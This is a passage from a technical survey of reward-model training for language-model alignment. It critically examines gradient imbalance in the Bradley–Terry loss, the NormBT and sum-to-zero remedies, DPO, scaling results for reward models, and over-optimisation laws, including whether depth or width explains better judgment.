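Suppose the head has length one and the two final vectors are 0.1 apart. The scores can then differ by at most 0.1, so the model can misrank this pair only slightly. If it ranks the pair wrongly by 0.05, the error factor is 0.51 and the head's gradient has length 0.05. Now take a pair whose vectors are 10 apart and which the model already ranks correctly by 2. The error factor is only 0.12, but the head's gradient has length 1.2, about 23 times as long as for the misranked pair.

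The backbone's gradient nearly cancels too if the two responses pass through its layers in nearly the same way. The loss pushes one score up and the other down, so the two responses contribute nearly opposite gradients to the same weights.

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a coding test. Two Go functions are supposed to return the largest prime factor of a number `n` that isn't prime. They differ by only one letter, since the first calls `isPrime(j)` on each candidate factor and the second calls `isPrime(n)`. Because `n` is never prime, the second function always returns 1. The backbone therefore reads almost the same text for both functions, although only the first works.

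Xie and colleagues found that among preference pairs with nearly the same error factor, the gradient norm rose with the distance $\|h_w - h_l\|$. They also compared the four categories of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest average gradients. Safety pairs were much farther apart, as one would expect when one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies.

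### NormBT

Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its final vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NormBT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mu_t}{\|h_w-h_l\|+\epsilon}\,\log\sigma(d)\right], \qquad \mu_{t+1} = 0.9\,\mu_t + 0.1\,\hat\mu_t$$

Here $\hat\mu_t$ is the mean distance in the current batch, $\mu_t$ is its running average, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the running average is 10, a pair at distance 2 gets a weight of 5 and a pair at distance 20 gets a weight of 0.5. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss by moving vectors apart to shrink the weight. In the head, the weight and the distance cancel, and the gradient's length becomes $\mu_t\,\sigma(-d)$ for every pair.

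Xie and colleagues trained all the weights of two instruction-tuned backbones, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, for one epoch. The training data were either 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets, or 80,000 curated pairs from Skywork. They tuned the learning rate for the plain loss.

| Backbone and training data | Reasoning, plain → NormBT | RewardBench average, plain → NormBT |
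|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 → 80.7 | 72.3 → 73.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 → 76.9 | 75.2 → 77.0 |
| Gemma-2B, Skywork | 77.5 → 80.7 | 78.6 → 80.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 67.1 → 74.6 | 80.3 → 81.5 |

(The four category scores for the plain Llama model trained on Unified-Feedback average 74.7, not the printed 75.2, so that gain may be slightly larger.)

Nearly all the improvement is in Reasoning. With Llama and the Skywork data, Chat fell from 86.0 to 83.8 and Safety from 89.9 to 88.8. In a check with five random seeds per method and 40,000 training pairs, Reasoning rose by 5.2 points, with a reported uncertainty of 2.1, while no other category changed by more than about half a point. This matches the theory's prediction, since the vectors lie closest together in Reasoning.

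The comparisons with other fixes are less clear. For Gemma on Unified-Feedback, clipping large gradients raised Reasoning from 75.4 to 78.0, about half of NormBT's gain. These were single runs, and the difference is close to the uncertainty in the five-seed check. Removing the running average $\mu_t$ cut the overall score to 67.8, well below the plain loss's score. But the runs used stochastic gradient descent, whose steps are proportional to the gradient, so removing $\mu_t$ also changed the size of every step. Many developers train reward models with Adam instead, which would not remove the imbalance between pairs within a batch but could well change NormBT's gains.

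Xie and colleagues also used the Gemma models to choose the best of up to 402 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, standing in for the true reward, scored the NormBT model's choices higher than the plain model's. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

NormBT changes the objective by giving close pairs more weight, which helps only if those pairs should count for more. A pair can be close because the backbone misses a decisive error, or because the responses are near-duplicates with an almost arbitrary label. Neither the plain loss nor NormBT distinguishes the two cases. Xie and colleagues argue that the first is more common in their data, which are mostly human-annotated or curated and exclude pairs with identical ratings. On noisier data, NormBT would give near-duplicates the largest weights.

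### Does a small distance guarantee a small gradient?

For the head, the gradient is exactly proportional to the distance. For the backbone, Xie and colleagues need an assumption:

$$\|G_w - G_l\| \le L_g\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

The constant $L_g$ has to hold for all the pairs in question. With it, they obtain a bound on the whole gradient:

$$\|\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}\| \le \sigma(-d)\;k\,\|h_w-h_l\|, \qquad k=\sqrt{1+(L_g\|w\|)^2}$$

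They call the assumption local smoothness. The usual smoothness condition limits how fast a derivative changes as the input changes, but here the limit depends on the output. Two quite different inputs can have the same output but different derivatives.

A backbone with two weights is enough to show this. Let $h = \psi_1 a + \psi_2 b$, where $a$ and $b$ are two features of a response and both weights equal one. A response with only feature $a$ and one with only feature $b$ both get $h = 1$. The distance between them is zero, so the head gets no gradient. But the derivatives of $h$ with respect to the backbone's weights are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With a head weight of one, the backbone's gradient has length 0.71, and a gradient step raises $\psi_1$ and lowers $\psi_2$, which separates the responses as it should. No finite $L_g$ satisfies the assumption in this example.

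NormBT would also give this pair a very large weight, $\mu_t/\epsilon$, and multiply an ordinary backbone gradient by it, so the assumption matters for stability as well as for the theory. An upper bound also does not determine how large the gradient is when the vectors are far apart, although the derivation of NormBT treats gradient and distance as proportional.

The measured correlation between the distance and the norm of the full score-gradient difference was mostly high. It was 0.93 for Gemma, while for Llama it was 0.68 at the start of reward-model training and 0.93 after some training. Part of this correlation arises because the full gradient includes the head's part, whose norm is exactly the distance. Even so, distance explained less than half of the variation in gradient size at the start of Llama's training.

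Depth affects the bound through $L_g$, because $G_w$ and $G_l$ contain the product of Jacobians down to every layer. A deeper backbone could make the bound looser or tighter. Gemma-2B has 18 layers and Llama-3.2-3B has 28, but the two also differ in width and pretraining, so the correlations can't show which effect depth has.

### Growing vectors and the sum-to-zero penalty

The distance between final vectors also changes during training. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that both the mean and the spread of this distance grew in 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama reward models.

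Hong and colleagues start by writing the score as $r = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the head's weights $w$ and the final vector $h$. The loss always falls as the score gap grows, but the head's length stayed near its initial value of one, so the gap had to come from the final vectors. They argue that the lengths of these vectors become too dispersed, which makes the model overconfident, and that it then scores unfamiliar responses badly.

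They attribute the head's constant length to small gradients, but the learning rate could also explain it. The rates were between 2 and 5 millionths, and an epoch had 400 steps. If the optimiser was Adam, which changes each weight by about the learning rate at each step, a head weight in the 3-billion-parameter models could hardly have moved by more than 0.001 per epoch. These weights typically start at about 0.02.

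Hong and colleagues' remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty on the mean score $\bar r$ of all the responses in a batch of $B$ pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\,\bar r^{\,2}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(r_{w,i}+r_{l,i}\big)$$

The Bradley–Terry loss does not fix the overall level of the scores, so this penalty keeps it near zero. The penalty does not restrain outliers, although Hong and colleagues say it does. The gradient of $\bar r^{\,2}$ at each final vector is proportional to $\bar r\,w/B$, which is the same for every response in the batch. A batch with scores of 100 and −100 has a mean of zero and gets no penalty. Hong and colleagues print a gradient proportional to each response's own score. That gradient belongs to a penalty on the mean of the squared scores, which would restrain outliers. Because the formula and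 the printed gradient describe different penalties, it is unclear which one produced the results.

If the runs used the formula as written, BSR moves the two vectors of a pair by equal amounts in the same direction, so it doesn't directly shrink the gap between them. It could still shorten vectors by removing a component that all the responses share. The head in these experiments has no bias, so the model can't satisfy the penalty by adjusting $b$ alone.

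The main experiment used Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion, among others, with four random seeds each. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, labeled 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback and so served as the true reward. Hong and colleagues then tested how well each model agreed with ArmoRM on new responses to the training prompts, on new prompts, on responses from four language models absent from the training data, and on both new prompts and new language models. The table gives results for the last and hardest test as Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

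| Loss | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.507 | 0.557 | 0.609 | 0.587 |
| With BSR | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.631 | 0.611 |
| BT-Hinge: no push once the gap passes a limit | 0.513 | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.569 |
| BT-DR: also pushes winners above zero and losers below | 0.494 | 0.520 | 0.585 | 0.556 |
| BT-Norm: divides the gap by the size of the two scores | 0.449 | 0.451 | 0.551 | 0.528 |

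BSR gave small gains in three of the four models. Within each family the gain was larger in the bigger model, but the bigger models are both deeper and wider.

### Before or after the final normalisation?

Pre-LN backbones such as Llama and Qwen apply one last normalisation after the top layer. The length of the residual stream vector grows with depth, and this normalisation removes most of the information in that length.

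Hong and colleagues don't state whether they measured $h$ before or after the final normalisation, but in their formula $h$ is the direct input to the head. In the standard implementations of these models, that input is the vector after the final normalisation. The argument also works only if $h$ is measured there, because normalisation cancels the residual stream's length before it can affect the score.

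After RMSNorm, a vector of width $H$ has length $\sqrt{H}$ if all the learned gains equal one. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has a width of 2,048, every response's final vector would then have a length of about 45. Lengths can differ only because the gains are unequal, which makes a vector longer when its large entries line up with large gains. The dispersion in these experiments therefore depends on the directions of the final vectors, and it is different from the growth in variance that makes late Pre-LN layers less useful.

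### Is dispersion the main cause of over-optimisation?

The abstract of Hong and colleagues' *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* calls dispersion "the main source" of over-optimisation, while a lay summary of the paper calls it "a major cause". The paper uses "over-optimisation" to mean that a reward model's accuracy rises on data like its training set but stalls or falls on new prompts and new kinds of response. By Lambert's distinction, that is closer to overfitting.

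The rival losses don't isolate the effect of dispersion. Hong and colleagues expected BT-DR to increase dispersion, and it did worse than the plain loss. But BT-DR also pushes every preferred response above zero and every rejected one below, so a mediocre answer that wins one comparison and loses another gets contradictory targets. BT-Norm removes the incentive for large scores, which should have helped if dispersion were the main problem, yet it did worst everywhere. Hong and colleagues conclude that vector length carries useful information and should be restrained only gently. That may be right, but BT-Norm is a poor test either way, because it also favours scores on opposite sides of zero.

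One of Xie and colleagues' control runs is closer to a clean test. They added a layer normalisation just before the Gemma model's head and kept the plain loss. Such a layer normally starts with equal gains, so it gives every final vector almost the same length. The RewardBench average stayed at 72.25, and Reasoning fell from 75.4 to 73.2. This is only one run on one small model, but removing nearly all the dispersion in length did not improve accuracy on a benchmark unlike the training data.

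A larger experiment used 80,000 Skywork pairs and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested the models on RM-Bench. The benchmark's hard comparisons pair a plainly written correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one, while in easy comparisons the correct answer is the more elaborate one.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
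| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Overall accuracy did not change, as the gains on hard pairs came with almost equal losses on easy ones. We would expect this if BSR had mainly weakened a preference for long, heavily formatted answers. That can still be valuable. Hong and colleagues cite a finding from the RM-Bench paper that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the quality of the trained policy, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it. The model in the first row is Skywork's released checkpoint, so some of the difference could come from the training recipe, but the steady change with $\lambda$ suggests that the penalty itself matters.

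The policy results are consistent with the same interpretation. Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against each 8-billion-parameter reward model, using $\lambda = 0.001$ for BSR. Average response length was 2,180 with the plain reward model and 1,337 with BSR. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers and corrects for length, the win rate rose from 8.41% with the plain reward model to 9.02% with BSR. The abstract reports this gain of 0.6 percentage points as a "7% increase", which is the relative change.

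The closest evidence on over-optimisation in the usual sense comes from another experiment, in which Hong and colleagues trained the policy against 3-billion-parameter reward models and tracked ArmoRM's score as a stand-in for the true reward. With the plain reward model, ArmoRM's score stalled in the second half of training while the proxy reward kept rising, whereas with BSR ArmoRM's score kept improving. The stall is a warning sign, but the score did not fall, and two runs can't show that dispersion caused the difference.

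Another way to make a reward model more robust is to penalise it for giving paraphrases of a response different scores. *reWordBench* (2025) trains with this penalty and tests reward models on reworded and otherwise transformed inputs. The penalty made the model more robust, even to transformations quite unlike paraphrasing, and a language-model judge preferred the outputs that the model selected. The method did not help on safety prompts, which were not explicitly part of its training data. Dispersion may well contribute to poor generalisation, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main cause.

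### The same factor inside the policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on a property of the objective with a KL penalty. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises this objective is $\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

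$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the score difference. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\hat d = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right], \qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\hat d)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

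Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta$ for the two responses. The gradient now passes only through the policy's layers.

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the error factor is 0.5 for every pair, whatever the reference model already prefers. How soon it saturates depends on $\beta$. To reach $\hat d = 5$ with $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have to grow by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about $5\times10^{21}$. A small $\beta$ therefore keeps the gradient from vanishing until the policy has moved very far from the reference.

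The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the tokens before the first difference contribute equally to $g_w$ and $g_l$ and cancel here too. In the two Go functions, DPO gets no gradient from any token before the `j` or `n` where they first differ.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the log-probability of the preferred response by about

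$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\hat d)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

This is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is large enough. Lowering the rejected response's probability then lowers the preferred response's probability too.

Suppose that a policy can give three answers to the mitochondria question and has a single adjustable weight, which controls how much technical language it uses. Answer A contains one technical term, B contains two, and "I'm not sure" contains none. The annotator prefers A to B, so DPO lowers the weight. If the weight falls by one, the probabilities change as follows:

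| Answer | Technical terms | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| B (rejected) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| "I'm not sure" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

A is now about four times as likely as B, up from 1.5 times, so the loss has fallen. But A has become less likely, and most of the probability has gone to an answer that no annotator compared with anything. A DPO step could not lower A's probability if each answer had its own independent weight, but in a language model, answers share practically all the weights.

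The effect can also reinforce itself, because unlikely tokens usually have larger log-probability gradients than likely ones. As the rejected response becomes less likely, $g_l$ therefore tends to grow, although the shrinking error factor works against this. A common safeguard is to add the ordinary log-likelihood of the preferred response to the objective, which pushes its probability up directly.

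## Do larger reward models judge better, and is depth the reason?

The Bradley–Terry gradient has the same form for a reward model of any size, so backbone size mostly affects how well the model generalises from its comparisons. Larger backbones usually judge better, especially when one answer is objectively right and there are enough comparisons to learn from. It is much harder to say whether their extra layers are the reason, because larger models are nearly always wider too. The evidence on size comes from preference training, but none of the main experiments varies the number of layers at a fixed parameter count.

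### WorldPM

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The answer with more net votes counted as the preferred one. Training went through the data once, with the Bradley–Terry loss and the same learning rate for every size. As training went on, they measured the loss on other datasets, and the effect of size depended on what each dataset tested:

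| Kind of test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: spot an error or an irrelevant answer behind good writing | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Objective: tell right from wrong answers in maths, code and science | No improvement on any of six sets | Weak improvement on two sets, worse on some harder ones | Improves on all six |
| Subjective: predict which answer people or GPT-4 liked better | No steady improvement | No steady improvement | No steady improvement |

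Wang and colleagues attribute the subjective results partly to style. In the StackExchange data, people tend to prefer longer answers, and reward models learn this preference first. Early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the preferred answer was longer and 57% where it was shorter. Further training raised the 57% without lowering the 82%, so the models came to depend less on length. This is an improvement, but it lowers accuracy on a test set whose annotators prefer long answers.

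To check this, Wang and colleagues predicted the test labels from the score difference and differences in length and formatting. With this correction, the 72B model beat the 7B model on subjective tests, except on labels from GPT-4. The correction is fitted to the test labels, so adding style features can only lower the loss. Better evidence is that the correction made more difference as models and datasets grew, as expected if the models were losing a preference that the annotators still had. Even with the correction, more training data did not improve the subjective results, and they do not explain why.

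The choice of test also affects when a developer would stop training. Wang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 256 responses to each prompt. On AlpacaEval, the 72B model's picks were best after it had trained on 0.6 million pairs, or 4% of the data. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is instructed to look for concise answers, the model's picks kept improving until 10 million pairs.

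### Size helps more with more data

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned 7B and 72B models on three ordinary preference datasets, either directly or after the StackExchange training. The table shows their average accuracies, corrected for style, on the five objective test sets of the PPE benchmark.

| Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuned directly, 7B → 72B | After StackExchange, 7B → 72B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 64.4 → 65.5 | 65.2 → 70.8 |
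| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 64.2 → 68.0 | 65.4 → 71.6 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 68.3 → 73.5 | 69.4 → 74.8 |

With 7,000 pairs and no StackExchange training, the model with ten times as many parameters was only about one point better. With 800,000 pairs, it was five points better. These datasets also differ in quality, but the first row uses the same 7,000 pairs in both columns, and adding StackExchange training there increased the larger model's advantage from about one point to nearly six. A large backbone may well contain the knowledge needed to judge a proof or a program, but it seems to take many comparisons before the score reflects that knowledge.

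The larger model's advantage was smaller on PPE's human votes, between 1.4 and 3.1 points across the same six comparisons. On RMB-Harmless, a safety test, it was worse in all six, by up to 3.8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that StackExchange training makes models too cautious about questions that only sound harmful. That can't be the whole reason, since the 72B model also did worse when they fine-tuned it directly.

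### What a tenfold larger model added in 2022

The gain on human votes is close to an older estimate from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained seven sizes of reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On comparisons about helpfulness, they fitted

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

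where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. They don't give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, as is usual in machine learning, a tenfold larger model adds $0.007 \times 2.3$, or 1.6 percentage points. If it is base 10, it adds 0.7 points. Going from the smallest model to the largest, a factor of 4,000, adds 5.8 points or 2.5.

The coefficient for data is about twice the one for size, so using ten times as many comparisons raises accuracy as much as using a model 140 times larger, whatever the base of the logarithm.

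Bai and colleagues did not intend the formula to be general. They fitted no formula to a dataset of summaries, where the learning curves changed abruptly between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. They suspect this is related to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries. Reward models with good average accuracy also made bad mistakes. In one test, the models strongly preferred a fluent explanation of American presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors over an honest "I don't know."

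### Over-optimisation and reward-model size

Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is only part of what matters in a reward model, because training a policy against it tends to find responses that it scores too highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before the true reward falls. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold reward*, as the true reward. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 pairs labeled by that model.

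They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in the main runs. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. (For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.) The gold reward, measured from its starting level, followed

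$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have separate values for each method, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold reward rises and $\beta$ how strongly it bends back down. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peak:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\;\; d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\;\; R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{RL}:\;\; d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1},\;\; R^* = \beta\, d^*$$

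With reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size of reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the models grew. A small fall in $\beta$ has a large effect because $\beta$ appears inside an exponential in the formula for the peak gold reward. With made-up numbers, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 106, and its height rises from 1.8 to 3.1. On this account, a larger reward model lets the policy improve for longer, but not faster at first.

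Gao and colleagues interpret the lower $\beta$ as greater robustness to responses unlike the training data. But the gold model has the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies and is only twice the size of the largest one. Larger proxies may therefore also do well because they make the same mistakes as the gold model.

Some other findings from the same experiments bear on size:

- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.
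- There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust, whatever combination of size and data produced it. If that is right, depth matters for robustness only as far as it lowers the validation loss.
- A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it started from a better position. Its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Two policy sizes are too few for a trend, but the larger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster.

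Bai and colleagues had also found larger reward models more robust. They trained separate reward models on two halves of their data, optimised policies against one and scored them with the other. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter model. But each policy was the same size as the reward model it trained against, so the low scores could be partly due to the policies being small.

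The formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward and finds that the formula has half the error of a quadratic fit. It also finds that smaller models extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as length, which matches WorldPM's result on style.

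### A new law for the amount of data

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple law relating gold reward to the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons the reward model learns from and $K$ is the limit on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point.

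The argument treats optimisation as picking the best item from a random sample. Suppose that the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ draws is then about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. A KL budget of $K$ allows roughly the best of $e^K$ draws, which gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and only a fraction $p$ of those are possible answers to a given prompt. The policy knows nothing about the others, so its gain $\Delta$ can't exceed

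$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of this limit when both budgets are large. They advise letting $K$ grow with the logarithm of $M$. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising $K$ by 2.3, which is about how much $K$ differs between the best of 100 responses and the best of 1,000.

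Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to provide the gold reward and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. They also reweighted the same responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward, to approximate the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$.

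For the 0.6B model, the curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the results with an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for a curve in $\log M$ and 0.803 for one in $\sqrt{M}$. The first two are hard to tell apart over this range, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted the 0.6B results slightly better. With exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ was the better fit for the 1.7B and 4B models. The abstract reports $R^2$ values of 0.97 to 0.99, but this range leaves out the noisy-label fits, which lie between 0.947 and 0.963.

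The theory is less well supported than the fit. It assumes that rewards are independent, so a comparison carries no information about any response outside it. But every test prompt in the experiment was new, so a reward model that learned only about its training pairs would not have improved on the test. The purpose of the pretrained backbone is to generalise to new responses, and the theory reduces that generalisation to the single number $p$.

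Some differences from Gao and colleagues arise because their law describes the whole curve, including the fall after the peak, while the new law describes only the height of the peak. In the construction that attains the new law, the proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons. Any policy's average proxy and gold rewards are then equal, so over-optimisation can't happen. Real reward models fall short of that ideal, and the theory doesn't predict by how much.

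One substantive difference is that reward model size changes $\beta$ in the older law, and so moves the peak, while the new law has no term for size. Size can affect the new law only through the fitted constants $a$ and $b$. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy. They found similar results for best-of-$n$ and reweighting, but both methods select from the same 8,192 responses. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a KL budget taken from the new law may well be too small for reinforcement learning. A developer also can't find the peak by looking at the gold reward, as the researchers could in the experiment.

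### Why InstructGPT used a 6B reward model

OpenAI had a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 when it built InstructGPT, but it used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that larger reward models could reach a lower validation loss but were less stable to train. The instability also made them less suitable as the starting point for the value function, a network that estimates during reinforcement learning how much reward to expect and that was initialized with the reward model's weights. Using 175 billion parameters for both would also have required far more computation. In preliminary experiments, the 6B reward models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies.

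That last result is a reason to be cautious about validation loss. A more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy, partly because it can still give the policy very little to learn from.

The decision is weak evidence about depth. The 175B model has 96 layers and the 6B model has 32, but the larger model is also three times as wide, so the comparison does not separate the effects of depth and width. The decision also does not show that very deep reward models are unstable in general, since WorldPM's 80-layer model completed its training on 15 million pairs with the same learning rate as the 1.5B model.

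About 12.6 million pairs into the 72B run, the gradient spiked and the training loss suddenly dropped. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. It could also have been an ordinary instability that happened to lower the loss, or a change in the data at that point, and a single run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. In Bai and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, the smaller models were harder to keep stable. They attribute this to the training data, which came almost entirely from 52-billion-parameter models and was unlike the text small policies produce.

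### Separating depth from size

The developers' published specifications show how the backbones in these experiments differ:

| Family | Parameters | Layers | Width | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 28 | 1,536 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 28 | 3,584 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 80 | 8,192 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 28 | 1,024 | Aouad and colleagues |
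| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 28 | 2,048 | Aouad and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 36 | 2,560 | Aouad and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | 6 billion | 32 | 4,096 | OpenAI, for InstructGPT |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | Not used as InstructGPT's reward model |
| Anthropic | 13 million | 4 | 512 | Bai and colleagues |
| Anthropic | 52 billion | 64 | 8,192 | Bai and colleagues |

Anthropic's models show the problem in its purest form, because their width is always 128 times the number of layers. A standard Transformer layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights, so a model with $L$ layers has about

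$$P \approx 12\,L\,(128L)^2 \approx 197{,}000\,L^3$$

For 64 layers this gives 52 billion, as it should. Since $P$ grows with the cube of $L$, the term $0.007\log P$ in the accuracy formula equals $0.021\log L$ plus a constant, or $0.021\log d$ plus another constant. The data therefore support "accuracy rises with depth", "accuracy rises with width" and "accuracy rises with parameters" equally well, and further analysis of these seven models could not distinguish between them.

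The Qwen families are more helpful because some neighbouring sizes have the same number of layers. In WorldPM, the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers. The 7B model began to improve on two of the objective tests where the 1.5B model had failed, and it did clearly better on the subjective tests. Those gains can't come from depth. They may come directly from width, or from the better representations that a wider model learns in pretraining.

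Going from 7B to 72B improved results on all the objective tests, but it also increased the number of layers from 28 to 80 and more than doubled the model's width, so depth is only one possible cause. Testing Qwen2.5-3B as well would have been informative because it is deeper than the 7B model but less than half the size. If depth were the main reason for better judgment, the 3B model should beat the 7B model on at least some of the harder tests.

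Something similar may be true of the over-optimisation curves. In the GPT-3 family, the models with about 350 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters all have 24 layers. If Gao and colleagues used these shapes for their proxies, part of the smooth fall in $\beta$ happened without a change in depth. The two smaller proxies in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, 0.6B and 1.7B, also differ only in width, so their similar fits are not evidence about the effect of depth.

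A proper test of depth would start from backbones like those in *DepthBench*, which vary in depth at a fixed total size. An experimenter could add a scalar head to each, train them all on the same comparisons, and measure accuracy on new pairs and the peak gold reward. The backbones would also need to have the same pretraining loss, or a difference could simply reflect a better or worse language model. The *DepthBench* pretraining results for ordinary Pre-LN models give little reason to expect a gain from depth.

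## Which layers carry preferences?

A reward model normally takes its score from the top layer of the backbone, so its accuracy doesn't show which layers contributed to the score. Researchers therefore examine the individual layers of trained networks. Most of the experiments below come from preference training. The experiments compare layers within one network rather than training networks of different depths, so they can suggest, but not confirm, which layers a shallower model might do without.

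### Probes and readouts

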